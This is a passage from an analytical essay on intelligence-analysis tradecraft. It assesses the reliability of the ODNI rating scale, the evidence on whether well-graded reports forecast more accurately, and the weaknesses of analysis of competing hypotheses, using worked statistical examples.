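$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{report}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{report}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{report}}$ is the variance between reports, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance that arises because some raters are harsher than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ covers all other disagreement. If the raters agreed on every report's score, the ICC would be 1. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

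For a single rater the ICC was 0.366 (95% confidence interval 0.268 to 0.495), so almost two-thirds of the variation in scores had nothing to do with the reports. Averaging several raters helps because a harsh rater and a lenient one partly cancel out. With $k$ raters, the rater and error variances are divided by $k$, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

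where $R$ is the reliability of one rater. The formula fits the results well:

| Raters averaged | Predicted from one rater | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

The match for 15 raters is uninformative because both figures come from the same data and the formula connects them exactly. The observed value for each smaller group size is an average over every possible group of that size. Across the 455 possible groups of three, the 95% interval ran from 0.416 to 0.800, so an agency that picked three raters might get a panel much less reliable than the average.

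If scores follow a normal distribution and no rater is consistently harsher than another, an ICC of 0.366 means that two raters would put a random pair of reports in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two separate panels of three would agree on the order about 71% of the time. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, but three is few if anything important depends on one report's score. By the same formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take six raters, and reaching 0.90 would take sixteen.

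The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. Graders who trained in the same office, or several copies of one AI model, may share a blind spot that adding more such graders would not remove.

### Visuals, and how the criteria fit together

The standard on visual information caused a surprising amount of the disagreement. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped it, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as from doubling the number of raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies an ICC of about 0.51 for a single rater, which is fair instead of poor.

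The likely reason is the phrase "where appropriate". If a report has no chart and arguably doesn't need one, one rater may give it 0 and another may give it 3. Raters who consistently handle such reports differently will disagree repeatedly. The standard may work better for real intelligence reports, which often include maps and satellite images, but ODNI could probably improve agreement just by telling raters how to score reports without visuals.

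The study also measured internal consistency, or how far scores on different criteria rise and fall together. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, averaged 0.606, which researchers conventionally call questionable. Dropping the visuals criterion raised it to 0.66, and also dropping the accurate judgments criterion raised it to 0.71.

This is a weak reason to remove either criterion. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each report, so the only variation was between the 15 raters. A high value would mean raters who were generous on one criterion were also generous on the others, which could come from leniency or a good overall impression. It would not show that reports with good sourcing also have good logic. A rubric that covers several qualities doesn't need a high alpha.

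The article gives the maximum total as 31, but seven criteria worth up to 3 points and one worth up to 2 add up to 23. The levels were probably numbered from 1 instead of 0, which would add 8 points to every report's total, bringing the maximum to 31, and leave the ICC unchanged.

### What the raters complained about

After grading, the raters filled in a questionnaire and spent three hours in a focus group. Their main complaint was box-ticking, since reports earned marks for having a feature rather than for doing it well. One said the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could score highly for a clear message even if it did not answer the question.

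Some thought the scale penalized effort. An analyst who gave a probability with no explanation could get "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could get a lower grade. An analyst who knows this has a reason to leave the explanation out.

Other complaints from raters help explain the disagreement. They found the gap between "fair" and "good" too wide, so a report in between could get either grade. Some criteria combined several things. Standard 1, for example, covers both sources and methods, but a report may describe its sources carefully and never mention its methods. Nobody had told the raters how much each criterion should count, and some adjusted their marks to fit their own view of what mattered.

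Most graders were fairly or somewhat confident in their grades. Of the 14 who rated how useful the scale was for separating good reasoning from good writing, eight called it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful.

### Would professional graders agree more?

Professional graders might do better than the Melbourne raters, because they know the standards and the jargon and may have graded hundreds of reports. Marcoci and colleagues doubt that experience would make much difference, since their raters were used to marking written work and research on expertise has found it hard to predict who will judge reliably. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

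Real reports are also harder to grade. The evidence may be secret, incomplete or deceptive, and no problem description contains everything a grader needs. Real reports may also be more alike in quality, because each goes through layers of review before publication. The Melbourne reports varied widely. Other platform users rated 40 of them, with scores from 10 to 85 out of 100. If the variance between reports were half as large and raters' errors stayed the same size, the ICC for one rater would fall from 0.366 to about 0.22, and the ICC for three raters would fall to about 0.46.

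ODNI's procedure also differs from the experiment's in that its two graders discuss their scores, while the researchers averaged independent ones. Discussion can correct a misreading, such as when a grader misses an important endnote, but it can also let the more senior or stubborn grader win. The third grader sees the agreed scores, so the three ratings aren't independent, and the figure of 0.608 can't be applied to ODNI's process.

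The agencies could settle much of this with scores they already collect. DIA's two graders score each report independently before they meet, so if the agency keeps those first scores, it can calculate how well the graders agree. The calculation needs some care because different pairs grade different reports. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) notes that older guidelines did not cover such incomplete designs.

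How much poor agreement matters depends on how an agency uses the grades. If it wants to know whether its analysts are bad at discussing alternatives, it can average over 100 reports, which removes most of the random error. But if it uses one report's grade in a promotion decision, the outcome may depend on which graders read that report. Harsh graders can also distort an average if the same few people grade everything from one office.

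### Objections to the scale's design

Even if graders agreed, they would have no rule for combining their grades into an overall score. Van Gelder notes this gap and suspects that managers will want a score anyway. The simplest method is to add up the grades on the eight standards that are scored numerically, for a maximum of 24. This leaves out Standard 8, arguably the most important, and gives charts as much weight as logic. A report that scored 0 on logic and excellent on the other seven would still get 21.

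Weights would help, but someone has to choose them, and the right ones probably differ between a crisis update and a national estimate. Multiplying the scores would rightly give the illogical report 0, but would also give 0 to an otherwise excellent report without a chart. Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the Melbourne study, suggested instead that a report be rated excellent overall only if its logic was excellent and everything else was at least good. This seems the best option because it stops an analyst from making up for a serious error with easy points elsewhere, though it still needs an exception for reports that do not need visuals.

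Using the scale also takes a lot of work. To grade the discussion of alternatives properly, a grader has to think of the plausible alternatives, work out what each assumes and implies, and check whether the report covers them. Van Gelder suggests this may be as hard as writing the report. A tired grader will be tempted to check only that the report has a paragraph on alternatives, which is the box-ticking the raters complained about.

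His last objection is that twenty-six pages of guidance may suit neither beginners nor experts. Beginners need explicit rules, and twenty-six pages may be too few, since whole textbooks disagree about what makes an argument logical. Experienced judges tend to notice quickly what matters in a case, so much of the guidance may distract them. But experts who skip the rules may be harder to check, and an analyst who gets a low grade deserves a better reason than a senior colleague's instinct.

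Agreement among graders also doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing, since they could all be rewarding neat headings. Van Gelder mentions another study by his team in which scores on ODNI's scale broadly matched judgments that team members had reached by a different method. This is mildly encouraging, but the team was checking the scale against its own opinions, and the study did not test whether high-scoring reports contain more accurate forecasts.

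### Other ways to grade reasoning

*What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale look like* (van Gelder, 2019) describes one alternative, a "stress test" idea from van Gelder's colleague Ashley Barnett. A report starts with full marks and loses some for each problem the grader finds. A competent grader can save time by stopping after finding a fatal flaw, and a paragraph on alternatives included only for show earns no marks. But a short, vague report gives the grader few faults to find and could score well, so the method needs a separate check that the analyst has answered the question. Analysts also learn less from this method about what they did well.

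Editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have tried using ODNI's scale before publication, turning it into a checklist and labelling each edit with the standard it served. Bishop, who worked with the team, says they originally wanted to measure how much editors improved reports, then realized that analysts might accept an edit more readily if they could see which standard it came from. Unlike grades, which come after the minister has read the report, the labels reach analysts while they can still fix it. The team has not yet shown that the labels improve analysts' work.

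In holistic grading, the grader makes a single overall judgment of the report. *Where might better ratings come from* (van Gelder, 2019) starts from the premise that every analyst and manager already has some ability to judge a report's quality. Holistic grading uses that ability, takes less time and avoids the problem of how to weight separate criteria. However, the grader's agreement with the conclusion can easily affect the score, and the analyst learns little from a 60 out of 100 alone.

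In paired comparison, graders read two reports and say which is better, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a ranking. Harshness no longer matters, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can pick the same report. However, the method requires more reading. Comparing each of 64 reports with 12 others takes 384 comparisons, or 768 readings, while three graders scoring every report would need only 192. The ranking is also only relative, so the best report in a bad year would still come first. To compare years, an agency would have to include some of the same reports each time.

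All of these methods grade the finished text. Zelik, Patterson and Woods, cognitive engineering researchers, instead proposed rating the analyst's work as low, moderate or high on eight attributes of rigour. These include how widely the analyst searched for information, whether specialists contributed, and how thoroughly the analyst checked whether the conclusion would hold if evidence were weaker or missing. This could give credit for work that doesn't appear in the text, such as a long search that found nothing. But graders would need the analyst's notes or an interview, and analysts may remember their work as more thorough than it was. Britain's audit trail would make this easier there than in the United States.

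A later proposal, by van Gelder and others, defines rigour as a combination of logicality, objectivity, thoroughness, stringency and acuity. According to Riehle, they argue that grades based on ICD 203 are not a valid measure of rigour, and that nobody has yet developed a good one.

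## Are reports that meet the standards more accurate?

A minister who hears that a report scored 22 out of 24 for tradecraft will probably trust its forecasts more. This makes sense only if high-scoring reports turn out to be more accurate than low-scoring ones, a property called predictive validity. No public study appears to have tested this, though the agencies may have done so in secret. A search of published work on ICD 203 and its rating scale, on the accuracy of intelligence forecasts and on forecasting tournaments found no comparison of reports' tradecraft scores with later events.

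The nearest published test is the Melbourne team's comparison of graders' scores with its own members' judgments. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman argue that the correlation is at least moderate even for novice graders, and that training can improve it substantially. The correlation also depended on how they combined scores on the separate standards into a total. As van Gelder points out, nobody has an independent gold standard for the quality of a report. But many reports contain forecasts, which can be checked against later events.

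The nine standards need testing even though they are sensible. As a warning, the National Research Council committee cites right-heart catheterization, in which a doctor passes a tube into the heart. The procedure was standard practice before a rigorous evaluation found that it increased death rates.

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) argues that intelligence agencies could make the same kind of mistake, because they prefer to learn from critical reviews of individual cases. People misremember their own forecasts. In one study, political experts remembered giving probabilities that were 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what actually happened than the ones they had given. Vague wording probably makes this worse. An analyst who wrote that a coup "could occur" may later sincerely remember having thought it probable if it happened,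 or improbable if it didn't.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose three analysts each forecast whether ten ports will close this year, and five of them do:

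| Analyst | Forecasts | Ports that closed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Boyd | 80% for five ports, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| Cole | 100% for Boyd's first five, 0% for the others | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.20 |

Ames is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events that Ames called 50% likely happened. But the forecasts are useless to a shipping company, because they don't separate the ports that will close from those that won't. This ability is called discrimination. Boyd has it and is also perfectly calibrated. Cole separates the ports exactly as well as Boyd but is overconfident, and so gets a worse score.

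The Brier score breaks down into parts that measure these qualities:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \; + \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2$$

The formula groups all $N_k$ forecasts that gave the same probability $f_k$. The share of those events that happened is $\bar{o}_k$, and the share of all events that happened is $\bar{o}$. The first term depends only on the events and is 0.25 for all three analysts. The middle term is discrimination, which lowers Boyd's and Cole's scores by 0.09 and leaves Ames's unchanged. The last term is the calibration error, 0.04 for Cole and 0 for Ames and Boyd.

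Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, so their scores run from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) uses this version, in which a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125, compared with 0.0625 under the formula above. The Brier scores below all use the scale from 0 to 1.

### The Canadian record

The most detailed public record of real intelligence forecasts comes from the Canadian unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to their judgments. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts in the unit's Middle East and Africa division wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The probabilities appeared only in the internal versions. Of the 3,881 judgments, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had a numerical probability. Two outside experts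 coded what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both coded. Removing forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and a few others left 1,514.

The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. These figures leave out forecasts with no number. When Mandel and Barnes included those and counted each as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

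The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. When the researchers replaced 75% with 90%, 25% with 10%, and so on, the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose these replacements using the same forecasts, so new forecasts would probably improve less.

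Underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a norm of caution because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. If so, standards could reduce accuracy, because a grader who rewards every added caveat would push underconfident analysts further towards 50% when they should be moving away from it.

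In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the questions were hard enough to show much skill. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Experts had rated the difficulty of each question after the event, when even a surprising outcome can look obvious.

Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested this objection in a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, this time by translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Forecasts made with near-certainty discriminated less well than the others, although they should have discriminated best if easy questions explained the results. The reports' key judgments were as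 accurate as their other judgments. This weakens the objection, though forecasts over five or ten years could still be much worse.

The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, could not be scored, which *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* attributes to imprecise language. Unclear wording can also mislead readers about forecasts that are accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reanalysed the Canadian data and found that forecasts lose substantial accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability words. For example, an analyst might correctly judge that a coup has a 90% chance but describe it with a word that the minister takes to mean 70%.

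Nobody graded the Canadian reports against ICD 203, so the results do not show that tradecraft standards work. A manager reviewed every forecast, and other experts usually commented on the drafts. This may have helped, but there was no comparison group of unreviewed forecasts.

### The American record

American reports are harder to score because they rarely contain numbers, so Lehner and his co-authors developed a method for inferring them. Several people read a report and write down the probability that its wording implies for an event. The average is a fair reading of the text if their numbers are close together, but a wide spread means the forecast did not tell readers much. Subject experts then judge whether the event happened, without having seen the forecast or the inferred probabilities.

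For example, a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers took this to mean that the forecast had between a 70% and 85% chance of coming true. One expert later judged the forecast wrong, and another could not say whether it was.

The researchers applied the method to ten public documents: the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates and eight reports from the private companies Jane's and STRATFOR. Experts could judge whether 144 of the forecast events had happened. Events described in stronger language happened more often. Readers put 34 events at about 80%, and 28 of them (82%) happened. The forecasts were slightly overconfident overall, and their implied probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average. This surprised Lehner and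 colleagues, who had expected analysts to have an illusion of accuracy. But only two of the documents came from the government, so the result is weak evidence about American agencies.

A later study of classified reports was much less favourable. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports had an excellent reputation, and each represented the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. Experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and inferred a probability for each forecast, with two or three readers for most questions. The researchers also put the questions to the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where participants use points to trade shares in possible outcomes and the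 price serves as a probability.

The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. The market had newer information, but this explains only part of the difference. When the readers also took recent events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. The readers' own estimates, made before they opened the reports, had an average error of 0.371. So these analysts were slightly more accurate than the reports, even though they knew less about each subject than the reports' writers.

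Except for the events they treated as least likely, the reports made events sound much more likely than they were:

| Probability implied by the report | Number of questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% |

These percentages imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered 18% to every question would have had an average error of about 0.30, as low as the market's and clearly lower than the reports'. Nobody could have known the 18% beforehand, but leading experts should easily beat a forecast that gives the same probability to every question.

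The method may be unfair to the reports, though. A report might warn that a country was at greater risk of "widespread internal violence", and the researchers would then ask whether a confrontation would kill at least 100 people in a week. The narrower event is less likely, so a reader who answers with the broader warning in mind will give too high a probability. The researchers left 28 questions in language closer to the original, and the reports did no better on those, so this can't be the whole explanation. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), Mandel questions whether the inferred probabilities represent the reports fairly. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points.

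This study is the closest public evidence to the reports that ICD 203 governs. It shows that a high reputation does not guarantee accurate forecasts. It can't show whether reports with higher tradecraft scores are more accurate, because it gives no scores and includes no weaker reports for comparison. Even with scores, a sample of 41 reports could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.43 or more.

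### Overconfident officials

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 numerical judgments of uncertainty made by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Some questions were about the current state of the world and others were about the future, such as the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were especially prone to false positives, giving high probabilities to things that turned out to be false. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the pattern was the same for civilians and military officers, men and women, and Americans and others.

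The Canadian analysts had the opposite fault. They were specialists writing about their own regions, and managers checked their work, while Friedman's officials gave personal answers to a set of questions. Review may make forecasters more cautious, but the two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison is weak. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance, which is more useful for an agency to know. If such a short lesson works, an agency should have to show that a full programme of tradecraft grading adds something more.

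### Does good reasoning on paper go with accuracy?

If accurate forecasters explain themselves differently from inaccurate ones, a rubric for written reasoning could in principle identify the accurate ones. Two studies have used computers to look for such differences. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski and colleagues studied the short explanations people wrote with their forecasts in several tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the event with similar past cases and weighed conflicting considerations against each other. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong, Ritter and Hovy used explanations from a public forecasting site and from financial analysts, and found that a model could predict a forecaster's skill from the language alone.

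Weighing conflicting considerations is close to what ICD 203 requires under alternatives and logic. But none of the nine standards explicitly requires an analyst to check how often similar events have happened in the past. This is a serious gap because, as the National Research Council committee notes, estimates based on the success rate of similar cases are generally more accurate than estimates based on the details of the case. An analyst could score full marks on the port of Kessa without finding out how often governments that make such preparations go on to close a port.

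These studies also can't show that writing better explanations makes anyone more accurate, because able people may be better at both. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. So did two things an organization can change, training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and noted growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. If an agency has an analyst's track record, a tradecraft score helps predict the analyst's accuracy only if it adds information the record lacks.

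Herek, Janis and Huth studied policy decisions instead of forecasts in *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987). They used historical accounts to look for faults, such as a failure to consider alternatives, in how the US government had handled crises since the Second World War. Crises handled with fewer faults tended to have better outcomes.

The coders knew how the crises had ended, and so did the historians whose accounts they used. This weakens the result as evidence that good process leads to better outcomes, which is how people often cite it. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated the same medical decision lower when the patient died, and a historian who knows that an invasion failed may look harder for the warnings that the president ignored. It is also unclear whether good process caused the good outcomes, because a slow crisis with good options gives officials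 time to consider alternatives and would probably end well even if they didn't.

### A study that would settle it

The most direct test would take reports that graders had already scored, extract every forecast, and see whether the higher-scoring reports were more accurate. The number of reports it needs depends on how strong the relationship is. A correlation of 0.2 would be modest but worth knowing about. If scores and accuracy both follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two random reports would also be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

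$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

The function arctanh converts a correlation into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly normal. With $r = 0.2$, the study needs 194 reports.

This assumes perfect grading. Random disagreement among graders hides part of the relationship, and so does luck in the outcomes:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{accuracy}}}$$

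The two $R$ terms are the reliability of the tradecraft score and of the accuracy measure. The Melbourne experiment by Marcoci and colleagues found a reliability of 0.366 for one rater and 0.608 for the average of three. Leaving luck aside for now, by setting $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ to 1, gives these numbers:

| Grading | Correlation the study would see | Reports needed | Gradings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
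| Perfect | 0.200 | 194 | 194 |
| One rater per report | 0.121 | about 530 | about 530 |
| Three raters per report | 0.156 | about 320 | about 960 |

An agency with plenty of reports should give each one to a single rater, which takes far fewer gradings. Three raters per report may be better if scoring the outcomes takes most of the work.

A study could need many more reports than this, because a report with only three forecasts may look accurate or inaccurate by chance. If the reliability of the accuracy measure were 0.3, a study with one rater per report would need about 1,800 reports. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real value. An agency could make the measure more reliable by choosing reports with many forecasts about separate events.

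A study of this question should have graders score the reports before anyone knows the outcomes, to prevent outcome bias. ODNI and the Defense Intelligence Agency already grade reports after publication, so they may have suitable scores. People who have not seen the scores should then determine what happened. The study should leave Standard 8 out of the total if its grade reflects how the forecasts turned out, because otherwise the total would partly measure the accuracy it is meant to predict.

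Dropping vague forecasts would favour reports with few clear forecasts, because a report with one safe forecast and ten vague ones would appear perfect. The researchers could instead have readers infer a probability from each vague forecast, and count it as 50% when readers disagree widely. They should also allow for how hard the questions are, for example by comparing each report's forecasts with the prediction market's estimates for the same questions on the day the report was published.

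Some forecasts change what happens, for example when a government acts on a warning. Lehner and his co-authors suggest having independent judges sort forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not. Researchers could then check whether the results differ between these groups.

A positive correlation between scores and accuracy would justify trusting high-scoring reports more. It would not prove that the standards improve accuracy, because the best analysts may score well and also forecast well for other reasons. To find out, an agency could randomly choose half of its draft reports for an extra tradecraft review, and have the analysts on the other half spend the same amount of extra time without a reviewer. It would record every analyst's probabilities before and after. If the review helps, the probabilities in the reviewed reports should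 move closer to the actual outcomes than those in the other half.

The results might differ by standard. Considering alternatives could make a forecast more accurate, but adding a map probably wouldn't. A weak correlation between total score and accuracy could therefore hide a stronger one for logic or alternatives. Testing the eight standards separately would take more reports, because running eight tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

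### Are the standards worth having anyway?

Accuracy is only one reason to have the standards, since several of their benefits do not depend on better forecasts. The National Intelligence University (2024) says their primary purpose is to govern the rigour and excellence of analysis.

One benefit of the standards is traceability. Suppose the agency learns in July that the harbour official in Kessa had been inventing his reports. If analysts described and cited their sources properly, the agency can find every judgment that relied on him, see what other evidence supported it and warn the readers. Without those records, the false information could stay in later reports for years.

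Clear communication can prevent serious mistakes even when the analyst's estimate stays the same. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the phrase, expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. A number would have avoided this misunderstanding, even if the estimate itself was wrong.

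Readers can also use a well-explained report to correct its conclusions. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers moved their own estimates away from a report's forecast 37 times after reading it, and 32 of those changes made them more accurate. Stastny and Lehner conclude that the reports contained useful analysis beyond their forecasts. But the sample is small, and because most of the events did not happen, lowering an estimate for any reason would usually have made it more accurate. Across all the questions, reading the reports did not make people significantly more accurate.

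Precise judgments also let an agency measure its accuracy and correct its errors. Researchers could detect the Canadian analysts' underconfidence because the forecasts used numbers, or phrases such as "likely" that they could translate into numbers. They couldn't have done so if the analysts had written only that things "could" happen. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that a closer fit between forecasting methods and structured analytic techniques would improve analysts' judgments about the future.

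Meeting the standards takes time that analysts could spend looking for new evidence, so the benefits have to justify that time. The benefits also vary by standard. Source descriptions and clear probabilities would be worth keeping even if they had no effect on accuracy, but it would be harder to defend making an analyst spend an afternoon on a chart to gain three points.

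## Do structured analytic techniques improve accuracy?

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that agencies recommend for meeting the standards in ICD 203. An analyst can meet all nine tradecraft standards without using any of these techniques. The directive's broad standard on objectivity comes closest to requiring them, since it requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias, but it doesn't name any.

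The techniques are easier to test than the standards because researchers can randomly choose which people use a technique, give everyone the same problem and see who gets closer to the right answer. Most published experiments study analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In the ones that measured accuracy, people who used ACH did no better than people who didn't.

### Three common techniques

In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the argument's assumptions and asks why each should be true and what would follow if it were false. For the port of Kessa, one assumption would be that Marovia's president wants higher transit fees. Analysts can also write down indicators in advance, such as pilots accepting foreign bookings again, which makes it harder to explain away news that doesn't fit their view.

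In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends both techniques, as well as ACH and red-teaming (in which colleagues argue from the adversary's point of view). He argues that they force analysts to spell out their reasoning and challenge their assumptions. The APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, describes such techniques as tools for slowing down and thinking more systematically.

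Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and to neglect the rest. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work across each row and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
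4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misunderstood.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

The fifth step is unusual because the analyst ignores all the supporting evidence. Heuer reasoned that evidence that fits the favoured hypothesis often fits its rivals too. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The US government's 2009 primer on tradecraft also calls it highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this.

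### A worked matrix

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Marovia intends to close the port (H1) or is bluffing (H2), and at first considers the two equally likely. The analyst then receives four pieces of evidence. The table shows how probable each one would be under each hypothesis, and how the analyst might rate it.

| Evidence | Probability if closing | Probability if bluffing | Rating for H1 | Rating for H2 |
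|---|---|---|---|---|
| The port company is still selling berths for late June | 50% | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| State television has not mentioned a closure | 50% | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| The government has not warned local importers | 50% | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| The government has cancelled the harbour pilots' contracts | 40% | 5% | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | | −3 | −1 |

The analyst rejects the closure hypothesis because it has three marks against it and the bluff hypothesis has one. Rating the cancelled contracts as "highly inconsistent" with a bluff, which counts as −2, doesn't change the result.

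Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the opposite answer. If the items are independent, the analyst starts with the initial odds and multiplies them by the strength of each item. The first three each favour a bluff by 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1, while the fourth favours a closure by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{1}{1.2} \times \frac{1}{1.2} \times \frac{1}{1.2} \times 8 \approx 4.63$$

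Odds of 4.63 to 1 mean the port has about an 82% chance of closing. Counting failed because it gave three weak hints more weight than one strong clue.

ACH doesn't define consistency, so it doesn't settle whether evidence with a 50% chance of appearing before a closure is "inconsistent" with a closure. A more careful analyst might say it isn't. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that some analysts may take consistency to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while others may take it to mean the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or a feeling that the two match.

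Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they use the rating scale differently. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and three count somewhat more strongly against B. Every analyst rates each of A's five items −1, for a total of −5. An analyst who saves −2 for extreme cases gives B a total of −3 and prefers B. Another who uses −2 freely gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. A third rates two of B's items −2 and the other −1, so the hypotheses tie.

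### Does weighting the evidence fix this?

Evidence is diagnostic if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. In the fourth step of ACH, analysts remove evidence that isn't diagnostic. This works here, because without the three weak hints only the cancelled contracts remain, and the analyst correctly prefers a closure. But twelve independent hints that each favour a bluff by 1.2 to 1 together favour it by about 8.9 to 1, which outweighs the contracts. An analyst who removed each hint because it was weak would wrongly prefer a closure.

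ACH software weights the ratings instead. In the scoring system that Karvetski and Mandel tested, modelled on a widely used program from the Palo Alto Research Center, the analyst rates each item's reliability and relevance as high, medium or low. If the contracts rate high on both and are "very inconsistent" with a bluff, a bluff scores −4. If the three hints are highly reliable but have low relevance, they count for −1 each against a closure, which wins with a score of −3. If the analyst changes only the hints' relevance, to medium, they count for −1.5 each, so a closure scores −4.5 and a bluff wins.

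The complete solution is to weight each item by the logarithm of its ratio, which is about 2.08 for the contracts and 0.18 for each hint. Adding these weights, with opposite signs for items that point in opposite directions, is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule, so the analyst has to estimate every ratio.

ACH also doesn't account for how often similar events have happened before. If one in ten governments that made such preparations had then closed a port, the starting odds of a closure would be 1 to 9, and the same evidence would raise the chance of one to only 34%.

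### The British experiment

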